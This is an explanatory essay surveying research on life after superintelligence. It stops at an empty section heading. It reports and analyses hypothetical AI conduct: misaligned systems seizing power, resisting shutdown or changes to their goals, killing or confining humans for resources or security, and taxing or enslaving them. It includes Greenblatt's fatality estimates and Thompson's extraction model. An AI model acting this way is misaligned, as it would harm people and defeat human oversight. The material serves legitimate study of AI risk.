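# How ordinary people would live after superintelligence: the risks of extinction, poverty and powerlessness, and how to prevent them

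## What it would mean for people to live badly after superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost every task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it similarly in a 2014 book, and Sparrow (2023) uses his definition in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. Some researchers add a condition about price. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Price matters to anyone who lives on wages, because an accountant keeps their job if a machine does the work better but costs more to run.

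Writers disagree about how superintelligence would affect ordinary people, meaning those who neither own AI companies nor govern states. Some expect everyone to die. Others expect poverty, neglect by rulers, or a long and comfortable retirement. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people use the same word, such as "doom", for quite different misfortunes.

No AI system met the definition of superintelligence in late 2026, but systems were quickly getting closer. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the leading systems can program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently over extended periods. In his view, this makes recursive self-improvement plausible, where an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the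 Frontier* (2026) that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, believes the leading labs will soon have AI that is smarter than the most capable humans in nearly every respect.

AI that can outperform people can't necessarily overpower them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, experts judged in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that current systems could not make humanity lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Readers can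 easily confuse the loss of control Christiano describes with the extinction in the headline.

### Who would be in charge

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. In Bostrom's well-known example, a machine built to make paperclips uses people as raw material because nobody managed to give it the reasons for wanting paperclips. An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans.

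An uncontrolled transition is a shift to superintelligence in which AI systems, or processes no human steers, determine the outcome. Takeover is the dramatic form, but control can also be lost without AI systems seizing power. For example, every company might hand its decisions to AI because its rivals have done so, leaving no human steering the transition.

In a controlled transition, the systems do what some person or group directs. Control might belong to an electorate, a company's board or a dictator, so everyone else could live well or badly. An uncontrolled transition would not necessarily be bad for people, since an AI that took power might conceivably treat them well.

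Disempowerment means that humans can no longer control meaningful resources or influence outcomes. It can be relative, meaning that people keep or raise their living standard but lose their share of influence, or absolute, meaning that they struggle to meet basic needs even if the economy is rich.

### Survival, living standard and a say

Three things are at stake for a person: staying alive, having a decent material standard of living, and having a say over their own life and society. People in rich democracies usually have all three, so it is easy to forget that a person can have some of them without the others.

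Poverty and powerlessness are separate ways to live badly after superintelligence, and a person could suffer either one alone. A woman might have a comfortable flat, good food and doctors who can cure nearly anything, but be forbidden to move to another city or publish a complaint, with no court or election through which she could change this. A man might keep all his rights, including the right to vote, speak his mind and sue the government, but be unable to afford to heat a room because machines do his old job for pennies and firms that run data centres outbid him for land and electricity.

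Survival differs from income and political power because people who die lose the other two as well. But a population can lose lives while the survivors keep their incomes and political power. This would happen if an engineered virus killed one person in ten and the rest returned to their jobs and still elected their parliaments.

Hunger, untreated illness and constant fear make a life miserable by anyone's standards. The most extreme possibilities are s-risks, the risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far. The man without heating is clearly living badly. It is harder to say whether the woman in the flat is, particularly if she is content.

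### Whether a kind master is enough

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks her contentment is irrelevant. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, about computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow observes that most people who worry about this ask how to make the machines friendly. He asks instead what would be wrong with being a pet even if the owner were kind.

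His answer comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the Republican Party. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces whoever interferes to track the interests of those affected, as they themselves see them. A tax law in a working democracy interferes with people, but they can contest it and vote out the government that passed it, so it need not dominate them. A dog whose owner gives it the run of the house has no such recourse, because it can roam only as long as the owner allows.

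Sparrow argues that a superintelligence that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator, however benevolent. He grants that there is something in the idea of an AI that acts as a mere executive, asking people what they want and carrying it out. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can check it when they remain unconvinced. The ultimate check on a government is that citizens can overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that did not want to give up power. Even an AI that was certain never to want to harm anyone would dominate people, in his view, because it could harm them if it wanted to, though he admits that this strains his intuitions about liberty. Making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent. Sparrow thinks only an AI that could not act against human interests would leave people free, but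 he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a being with them would count as a genuine agent.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's test of freedom, which is that free citizens, rich or poor, can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People under a superintelligence would have reason to pander to it, as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them, and would struggle to plan while wondering how it would respond. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

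Whether people would be free under a kind superintelligence depends on what freedom means. Many people hold what philosophers call the negative view, that a person is free if nobody actually stops them, even if somebody could. On that view, its subjects may be as free as anyone alive today. Sparrow suspects that the view serves the interests of many who write about friendly AI, because the organisations that fund them already have vast power over the people who use their products. That may be true, but it isn't an argument against the view.

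The weaker part of Sparrow's argument is probably his assumption that no human check on a superintelligence would hold. He takes it from the writers he is criticising, and calls it an article of faith among them. Pettit's definition includes the phrase "to the extent that", so domination comes in degrees, and Sparrow needs the assumption to conclude that it would be complete. If some checks did hold, people would be less free than now without being pets. His argument also applies more widely than its title suggests. A ruler whose obedient AI systems made revolt impossible would dominate everyone else in the same sense, so a controlled transition does not escape the problem. And the argument concerns only the third of the three things at stake. On this account, a kind superintelligence and a cruel one take away the same freedom, though people would clearly prefer to live under the kind one.

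The economist Jakub Growiec tries to say what a good future under superintelligence would contain. He begins with what people seem to pursue in practice, which is to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find new ways of doing all three. He sums this up as control. To get from individuals' goals to humanity's, he borrows "coherent extrapolated volition", an idea the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. It is roughly what people would jointly want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be.

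Growiec thinks nobody can fully know this volition, because each new technology changes what people can imagine wanting. He tentatively suggests that people would want humanity to control as much of the world's matter and energy as possible and be subordinate to no one. They would also want to control their own health, to be free of pain, ageing and, if possible, death, and to understand the world better. For him, a good future is one in which a superintelligence pursues all this on humanity's behalf and never starts increasing its own control to humanity's detriment.

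Growiec also believes that humanity wants, among other things, to keep control, and he suspects that even a bloodless handover that looked good in theory would turn out badly. He admits that he cannot prove this. If he is right, the only good future he can describe begins with people giving up control, which they would refuse to do. He says he cannot picture a concrete path to that future.

The premise that people want control above all is open to doubt, because they hand it over every day to surgeons, pilots and pension funds, and feel better for it. But they can usually take it back, or at least choose a different surgeon next time. After superintelligence, they would miss the power to change their minds, which brings Growiec's worry close to Sparrow's.

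### Where people's income comes from

Describing the situation of the man who has a vote but no heating requires different terms, which come from economics. Suppose a bakery has $1,000 a day left after paying for flour and electricity. If $600 goes to the bakers and $400 to the owner of the shop and ovens, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. A country's labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and its capital share is the rest, which goes to owners.

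When machines get cheaper, the effect on the bakers depends on how easily the owner can replace them with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to bakers and the owner responds by using about 10% more machines per baker, the elasticity is 1, and the split of income stays roughly the same. If the owner can hardly substitute at all, because someone still has to shape the loaves, the elasticity is below 1. Adding ovens then makes the owner need bakers more, and the labour share rises. If a machine can knead, shape, bake and serve, the elasticity is above 1, and adding machines raises the capital share.

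Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. If the bakery's income grows to $10,000 a day while the bakers' share drops to 20%, they take home $2,000 between them, more than three times what they had. The danger is that wages themselves fall, in the worst case below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage a person can survive on. People could then live only on what they own or what others give them.

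Whether others give people anything may depend on people's bargaining power, meaning what they can withhold to make others take account of them: work, taxes, military service or consent. Bakers can stop the supply of bread by going on strike, but not once machines can bake it without them.

### What specialists expect

Specialists have estimated the probability of some of these outcomes, but seldom of each one separately. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority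 gave high estimates. Since the question combined the two outcomes, the answers don't show how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much is for people surviving without influence.

More than half of the researchers also thought that AI's effects on authoritarian control and on inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. These concerns relate more closely to how much say people would have and to their living standards, but the answers don't show how likely the researchers thought such harms were.

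There are reasons to treat these figures with caution. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Wording plainly affected the respondents' answers on other matters. They gave even odds that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, though the two mean nearly the same thing. The results also depend on who answers. When the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, who had chosen to attend, took an adapted version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question before anyone had spoken, the median fell in the 40–60% band.

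Individual estimates of the chance of doom are even less precise. The highest that Axios collected is 99.99%, from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and the lowest is from Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Some people mean extinction by doom, while others include the loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who puts the chance at 10–20%, calls all such estimates wild guesses.

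*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 panel survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer to separating the risk of dying from the risk of losing a say. Between 19 May and 10 June, AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts that chance at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 1% and 2%. In the same rapid-progress scenario, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have turned authoritarian by 2040.

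So these experts think people in some large democracies are more likely to lose their political say than AI is to kill a tenth of humanity, and they expect that loss sooner. The comparison is rough, because a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction, and citizens of an authoritarian state still live under human rulers, whom they have sometimes managed to overthrow. Neither question covers whether people could afford a decent life.

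## Whether a misaligned superintelligence would leave people alive

An AI takeover would by definition leave people powerless, but it might not kill them. Researchers' predictions range from near-certain extinction to a long and comfortable captivity. Both sides accept that an AI with effectively all power and no reason at all to keep people alive would end up killing them. They disagree about whether it would have such a reason, and about what would count as keeping people alive.

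Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are the best-known advocates of the view that everyone would die. They published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That estimate covers every step from the building of a superintelligence to the last death. Most of their critics make a narrower estimate of how many people would die after a successful takeover.

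Yudkowsky and Soares don't mean their title to claim complete certainty. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him.

### Why indifference would be enough to kill everyone

Soares gives the basic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He imagines an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people and could use more resources to pursue its aims. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also store energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't repeated in years, that burning the living things in a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight over that area for a day.

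Soares argues that an indifferent AI would harvest the forests as long as they yielded more energy than the harvesting took. That energy is very little compared with the Sun's output, but the AI could use both. The extra energy early on might let it reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

A misaligned superintelligence could also kill everyone by blocking sunlight, even if it left Earth itself alone. It might build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light. If it built one around the Sun and left no gap for light to reach Earth, Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, who disputes much of Soares's argument, thinks it more likely that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate. People would then die as a side effect, much as fish do when a company dams their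 river.

An AI that cared only about events inside computers would be no safer. It would still need matter for more processors and a way to cool them, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*.

Soares adds a motive that has little to do with resources. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to watch all of them forever while they tried to outwit the monitoring. MIRI makes the more general point that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, people who get in the way are an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is anyone who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal.

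However, an AI might need few resources to watch people. One reader replied to Soares that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little compared with what human bodies consume, and that the guards could also run the places where people lived. If so, fear of rivals would be a strong motive for killing people only while the AI was too weak to maintain guards.

Soares doesn't think the survival of cows, despite humans' far greater power, shows that a misaligned superintelligence would spare people. Nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow, he argues, and herds may shrink once laboratories can grow meat. He thinks horses are a better guide. Their numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the rest remain because some people enjoy having them around. People would survive in the same way if an AI enjoyed having them around.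 But Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as fully giving it the goals its developers intend.

### What an AI with odd preferences would keep

Training on an enormous amount of human writing might lead an AI to care about people a little, and so to give them a small amount of exactly what they would want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the AI is much more likely to pick up a preference that resembles concern for people but differs from it somewhere. A superintelligence could then satisfy that preference so thoroughly that the difference determined what happened to people.

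One analogy is with human conservationists, who want to preserve nature but might well remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably also want to change it in some ways.

An AI could satisfy even a promising preference in ways that are bad for people. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, in which case humanity would end the first time somebody wished for that. It might keep people apart for their own safety, but most would still ruin their minds or their lives with careless wishes. It could hold everyone to the morals of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could also decide that all animals count almost equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous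 of them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real outcome to be stranger than these examples.

An AI's curiosity about people wouldn't do much to protect them either. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that an AI that liked interesting minds could build more interesting ones out of the matter people are made of. If it valued people as history, it could record how their atoms were arranged. The book's *Resources for Chapter 5* argues more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

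This is a good argument against assuming that a slightly friendly AI guarantees people a good life. It is a weaker argument that everyone dies, because people survive in several of the outcomes on the list. After a long exchange with Christiano, Soares said he had moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI might warp existing people instead of killing them.

Christiano thinks the target is wider than Soares believes. When people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they usually try something else. An AI that did the same wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to learn that people don't want to be killed. The question is then whether an AI would care about what actual people want or about some idea of people that it could improve on, and neither man has much evidence about that.

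### How little it would cost to spare people

The survival case starts from a price. The Sun shines in all directions, and by the time its light has travelled the distance *d* to Earth it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². With *R* at 6,371 km and *d* at 149.6 million km, Earth's share is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

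or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a gap for Earth would give up roughly one watt in every 2.2 billion. The same share of a $200 billion fortune is $90.

Yudkowsky uses a comparison of this kind to make the opposite point. According to a reader's comment on Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he likens the light Earth needs to a couple of dollars for a billionaire, and billionaires don't hand you a couple of dollars just because they can afford to. Nesov replies that a billionaire has too many possible claimants to satisfy them all. Giving $90 to each of eight billion people, for example, would take $720 billion. Humanity as a whole would be a single, conspicuous claimant, and sparing it would take only a small share of a superintelligence's resources.

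An AI that spared people would probably lose less from leaving Earth its sunlight than from delay. Keeping Earth habitable would slow its building, and a later start would leave fewer galaxies within reach. In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He estimates that everything an AI could gain by killing people comes to between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. For present-day humanity, a trillionth is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist.

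Because sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, Christiano argues, even a very faint preference for their survival or their death would outweigh the incidental gain from taking their resources. So he thinks the argument from indifference leaves out the important question of whether an AI would care a tiny amount. Humans, the only available example of a highly intelligent species, have many messy preferences, including a little concern for creatures too weak to demand it. AI systems also learn from human writing, although researchers dispute how much of what they learn would last. Christiano could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a bit, but not one as low as 10%.

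He thinks an AI takeover has about an even chance of killing billions of people, mostly for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with each other might need to seize whatever resources they could. A weak AI might kill people to carry out threats or because it had no other way to make itself safe from humans. Or an AI might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning Earth in particular into a data centre.

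Soares replied that he had only meant to explain why an AI that didn't care about people would kill them, and confirmed that he doesn't think much about the rest. His main concern is what happens to the whole reachable universe, and a few survivors on a "spare asteroid" would hardly affect that. Another reader objected, probably rightly, that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die.

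### Comfortable and permanently powerless

Nesov goes further than Christiano. He thinks that if AI development continues on its current course, a likely outcome is that people survive with a very good standard of living but never regain control of more than a tiny part of the universe.

Nesov argues that the powerful treat the weak badly because they gain from it. Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions for what the animals yield, and conquerors exploited the conquered for much the same reason. He thinks a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no such motive. Writers who think an AI would put people to work disagree. Nesov also thinks a superintelligence could be generous with little effort. A human government that wants to cure a disease needs money, doctors and years of research. A superintelligence would already have the knowledge and would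 be limited only by matter, energy and time. It could use whatever share of these it set aside for people to give them about as good a life as that share allows.

Even if people survived, the AIs would take nearly all of the galaxies within reach, which an estimate cited by Nesov puts at about four billion. He thinks this matters because it would stop any person from ever becoming the equal of the AIs in charge. In the very far future, as usable energy ran out, it would also limit how long human civilisation lasted.

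Nesov's case is stronger on living standards than on survival. He agrees that it fails unless AIs have at least a slight wish for humanity's welfare, comparable to the reluctance most people would feel about letting a civilisation of octopuses die out when they could save it safely and with trivial effort. A reader of his post called this balance fragile, because AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out, while AIs that valued them slightly more would share actual power. Nesov also leaves open the risk of enormous harm before the AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

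Nesov expects "the future of humanity" to survive, but that doesn't mean the people now alive would. He admits that a stingy enough superintelligence could let everybody die and later restart the species from genetic data and internet archives.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on this question. He calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Every figure is a guess, but the notes are useful for showing which guesses affect the answer.

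Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has succeeded and asks what happens to people. By extinction he means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their brain without their informed consent, for example to make them adore it, and they become an extremely different person. If an AI scans someone's brain and runs it as a computer program, an "upload", he counts that person as having survived only if they agreed to this or would be content with it on reflection.

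He first considers deaths from industrial growth. He thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive. Part of that motivation comes from the AIs' own preferences, and the rest, which he later guessed was the larger part, comes from the possibility that someone else would reward them. They might meet aliens who would give them something in exchange for living humans. They might also make "acausal" bargains with beings they could never contact, in which each side does what the other would want because it expects the other to do likewise.

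He puts the chance that a slight motivation fails to save people at around 20%, so slight motivation exists and suffices in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of takeovers, which he rounds to 70%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance that AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people. This lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%. Some AIs might not want rapid growth at all, which helps a little more. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Averaged over all takeovers, about 30% of people die this way. Extinction accounts for 15 of those percentage points, and the rest is split roughly equally between other disasters that kill a large share of humanity and milder ones.

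Greenblatt then considers AIs that want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to death. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with strange desires about them. He thinks most AIs would drop such specific desires on reflection. He puts the chance of mass death from this cause at 8% and of extinction at 4%.

The last cause of death is the seizure of power itself. An AI might release a virus to disable resistance, or several AIs might try and fail before one succeeded. If industry hasn't already caused extinction, Greenblatt expects the seizure of power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. A weaker AI would probably need to kill more people. In later discussion, he said he was partly persuaded by a comparison with coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Critics replied that coup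 leaders want a population to rule, and an AI might not.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Hostile motives | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| The takeover itself | no figure | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | no figure | about 25% | about 50% |

The three extinction figures add up to 24%, or about a quarter. In the other three quarters of takeovers, Greenblatt says, around 35% of people die. That adds about 26 percentage points (0.75 × 35%), bringing the expected death toll from a takeover to about half of humanity.

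He doesn't show how he got the 35%, but it roughly follows from his earlier estimates. If we leave out the extinctions, industry kills about 16% of people, the takeover about 21% and hostile AIs perhaps 3%. If these risks are independent, 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 = 0.64 of people survive all three, so 36% die.

The estimate depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would care even a little. A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of the argument but couldn't put that chance above 10–15%. He assigned about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of the universe, and most of the rest to aliens. If the 85% is replaced with 12% and the rest of that step is unchanged, slight motivation would save people from industry in only about 10% of takeovers. Industry alone would then kill most of humanity in nearly all the others. Greenblatt and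 Soares therefore disagree largely because of this one number, and nobody knows how to measure it.

### Where a slight motivation could fail

An AI that cared slightly about people might still leave them nothing. Someone who likes coffee a hundred times as much as tea drinks coffee every morning, rather than switching to tea one morning in a hundred. If sparing Earth meant giving up a billionth of four billion galaxies, the AI would lose four galaxies, each with something like a hundred billion stars. It might sincerely prefer a universe with people to the same universe without them, and still choose the four galaxies over sparing Earth.

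Greenblatt replies that by a slight motivation he means a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large that amount is in absolute terms. He thinks people often care in this way, since hardly anyone would kill the inhabitants of a planet to gain an extra galaxy. That answers the objection, but it also makes his 85% a bolder claim, because the AI has to care about people in a way that doesn't weaken as the amount at stake grows.

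The calculation could also fail if the AI is impatient. A month's delay matters little to an AI that values the distant future as much as the present. But if the AI discounts the future by 1% a year, the delay reduces the value of everything it wants by about 0.08%, which is about 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt acknowledges this, and adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

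An AI would give up much more by sparing people if it were competing with other AIs. Imagine two rivals with equal numbers of factories, which double every month. If one pauses for a month to move people to safety, it ends up with half as many factories as the other, so its share of the total falls from a half to a third. The two could agree to pause together, but only if each could trust the other. Christiano thinks conflict of this sort is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

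Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. But such an AI could spare people by giving up very little, which makes his conclusion that it would kill them somewhat harder to reach. Christiano is more hopeful about survival, but he has a similar difficulty, because he takes seriously a more contested world in which AIs would have more reason to kill people.

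An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive might also never act on it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out very minor wishes unrelated to their main business, even when doing so would take very few resources, and Greenblatt thinks it possible, though unlikely, that AIs would be too.

John Clark Levin, another critic of the estimate, doubts that a takeover would often kill many people but spare many others. He compares it to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that only some passengers survive. He also expects that people would resist desperately if, say, the oceans were about to boil. They would then either win early or give the AI a motive to kill the rest. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths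 rise very fast. And he doesn't trust an AI to weigh calmly how many galaxies it would give up by sparing people, since current systems that defy their users often seem confused or malicious.

In his overall forecast, Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He says this implies that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That figure is right if takeovers make up the first two groups and those in the second kill half of humanity, since (29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89. Most of the 63% must then be futures without a takeover.

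Levin and Greenblatt are closer on the shape of the outcome than they seem. Greenblatt's 50% is an average and doesn't mean that half of humanity dies in a typical takeover. He says the seizure of power could kill most people or almost nobody. They differ more on the chance of mass death. Levin's point about resistance has some force here, because an AI that still has opponents can't treat people as a minor drain on its resources. It has less force for an AI that gains complete control before anyone knows to resist.

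### How the survivors would live

An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do it in several ways, and the ways that use fewer resources would preserve less of people's old lives. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would take the most, although probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters while industry consumed the planet would take less, and keeping people only as uploads might take around a trillionth.

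On a preserved Earth, the AI would do most of its building elsewhere in space and leave the climate alone. People could keep their homes, farms and families. If Nesov is right, they would also have medicine and comforts far beyond today's, but an AI that wanted only to avoid killing them could leave them to manage with what they had. In either case they would probably live under some rules they couldn't change, because the AI would still have reason to stop them from building a rival. It might restrict advanced computers, or post the guards that Soares's reader described. Sparrow, who objects even to a kind master, would consider all these people dominated.

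Life in a shelter would be a bigger change. Greenblatt thinks rounding people up and housing them would probably delay an AI by less than a month, which means moving some eight billion people from their homes in a few weeks. The oceans outside might boil, and people would depend on the AI for air, food and space, with nowhere else to go. Their quarters might be cramped or luxurious. Luxury would take almost no extra resources at this scale, but an AI motivated only enough to keep people alive might not provide it.

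People disagree about whether someone who has been uploaded has survived. Soares reports that most people he meets doubt that a digital copy would be them. Greenblatt's definition relies on consent, but consent might mean little if the AI had first made death or a bare shelter the only alternatives. A copy that the AI stored and never ran would in effect be dead. Running copies could live very comfortably, since simulated food and housing cost almost nothing, but their safety would depend on whoever controlled the computer. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that puts everyone into a simulation and then doesn't intervene, so the first people to master the environment rule the rest until the stars die out.

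In the most plausible survival story they know of, people come back after a longer delay. A footnote on the book's website describes an AI that keeps records of the people who once lived, meets a distant alien civilisation and sells it a copy. The aliens then use the copy to run the humans in a kind of zoo, for purposes of their own, so it would be debatable whether everyone had technically died.

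## The view that an AI would trade with people, tax them or put them to work

Christiano, Greenblatt and Nesov expect people to survive a takeover mainly if an AI cares about them slightly or hopes that someone will reward it for sparing them. Some economists and lawyers think an AI's self-interest might be enough to make it spare people. An AI that wanted the things people make would lose by killing the people who make them, so it could keep them alive even if it didn't care about them at all.

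How well people lived would then depend on how the AI obtained what they made. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, uses a simple model to compare four cases, each meant to be worse for people than the one before. The model's superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must buy it or steal it.

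### From customers to subjects

In the mildest case, governments can still punish the AI. It gains most by stealing zinc and getting away with it, less by buying it at the market price, and least by stealing it, then losing it and paying a fine. So it buys the zinc if it expects to be punished. People will punish it only if enforcing the law costs them less than the theft, so they would tolerate small thefts, as shops tolerate some shoplifting. Apart from these thefts, they would keep their property and sell their goods at market prices. They would also keep a political say, because their own governments would still hold power.

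Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong AI neighbours. If it takes everything, people move their production to a rival's territory and it earns little. It can instead skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. People do best if the AI trades, worse if it skims, worse still if they have to flee, and worst if they stay where it robs them. Their living standard depends on how much the neighbouring AIs would take and how easily people can move. A young engineer could probably leave, but someone caring for a sick parent might not be able to. People have no vote, and moving would be pointless if the AIs agreed not to compete.

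With a single dominant AI, nobody can leave at all. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, that a ruler who expects to stay has an interest in keeping subjects productive. Suppose that taking everything gives the AI *S* in the first period and only *s* in each later one, because people stop bothering to produce much. Taxing gives it *T* every period. Its patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values income one period later compared with income now. Taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), so taxing is better if

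δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left-hand side is what the AI loses later by stealing, and the right-hand side is what it gains now. If *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the AI taxes people as long as δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. With δ at 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. If each period is a year, only an AI that discounted next year's income by more than a third would steal. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be more patient than that, because a digital mind has no natural lifespan. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims or steals.

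If people in this example produce 100, they keep 60 and get no public services for the other 40. But the AI would take more if it could do so without making people work less. If they would work just as hard for 15, it would take 85. Under this model, people could therefore live in anything from modest comfort to bare subsistence, and they would have no say.

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because other AIs might soon push it out. It has no future income to protect, so it will take any stockpile it finds. Thompson's solution comes from Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, which leaves the AI little to steal. The AI then gains most by paying in advance for zinc that people produce later, less by ignoring them, and least by stealing their few supplies. If the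 zinc is worth 30 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 20, it will pay in advance as long as it values a later delivery at least two thirds as much as an immediate one. People then live as paid suppliers. A less patient AI leaves them alone, and they live at subsistence.

Thompson ranks this case below taxation, but in the model paid suppliers appear to do better than taxed subjects. The bigger problem is that the model gives the AI no way to take back its payment, though a superintelligence presumably could. The model also treats humanity as a single producer, which leaves out how hard it would be for billions of people to withhold their work together.

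Thompson treats slavery as a version of the single-ruler case. An owner who takes everything a person makes still loses if that person falls ill. A patient AI would therefore provide food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract over time. Thompson concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty".

That protection applies only to cruelty that lowers output. It doesn't cover punishments that make people work harder, or an AI that wants to cause suffering for its own sake. It also gives an AI no reason to feed someone whose work will never be worth the food they eat. Caribbean sugar planters owned people for life, yet many worked them to death because buying another captive cost less than keeping one healthy. The model has only one producer, so it can't show whether everyone would live modestly or healthy adults would live well while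 the old and disabled got nothing.

### When people's land is worth more than their work

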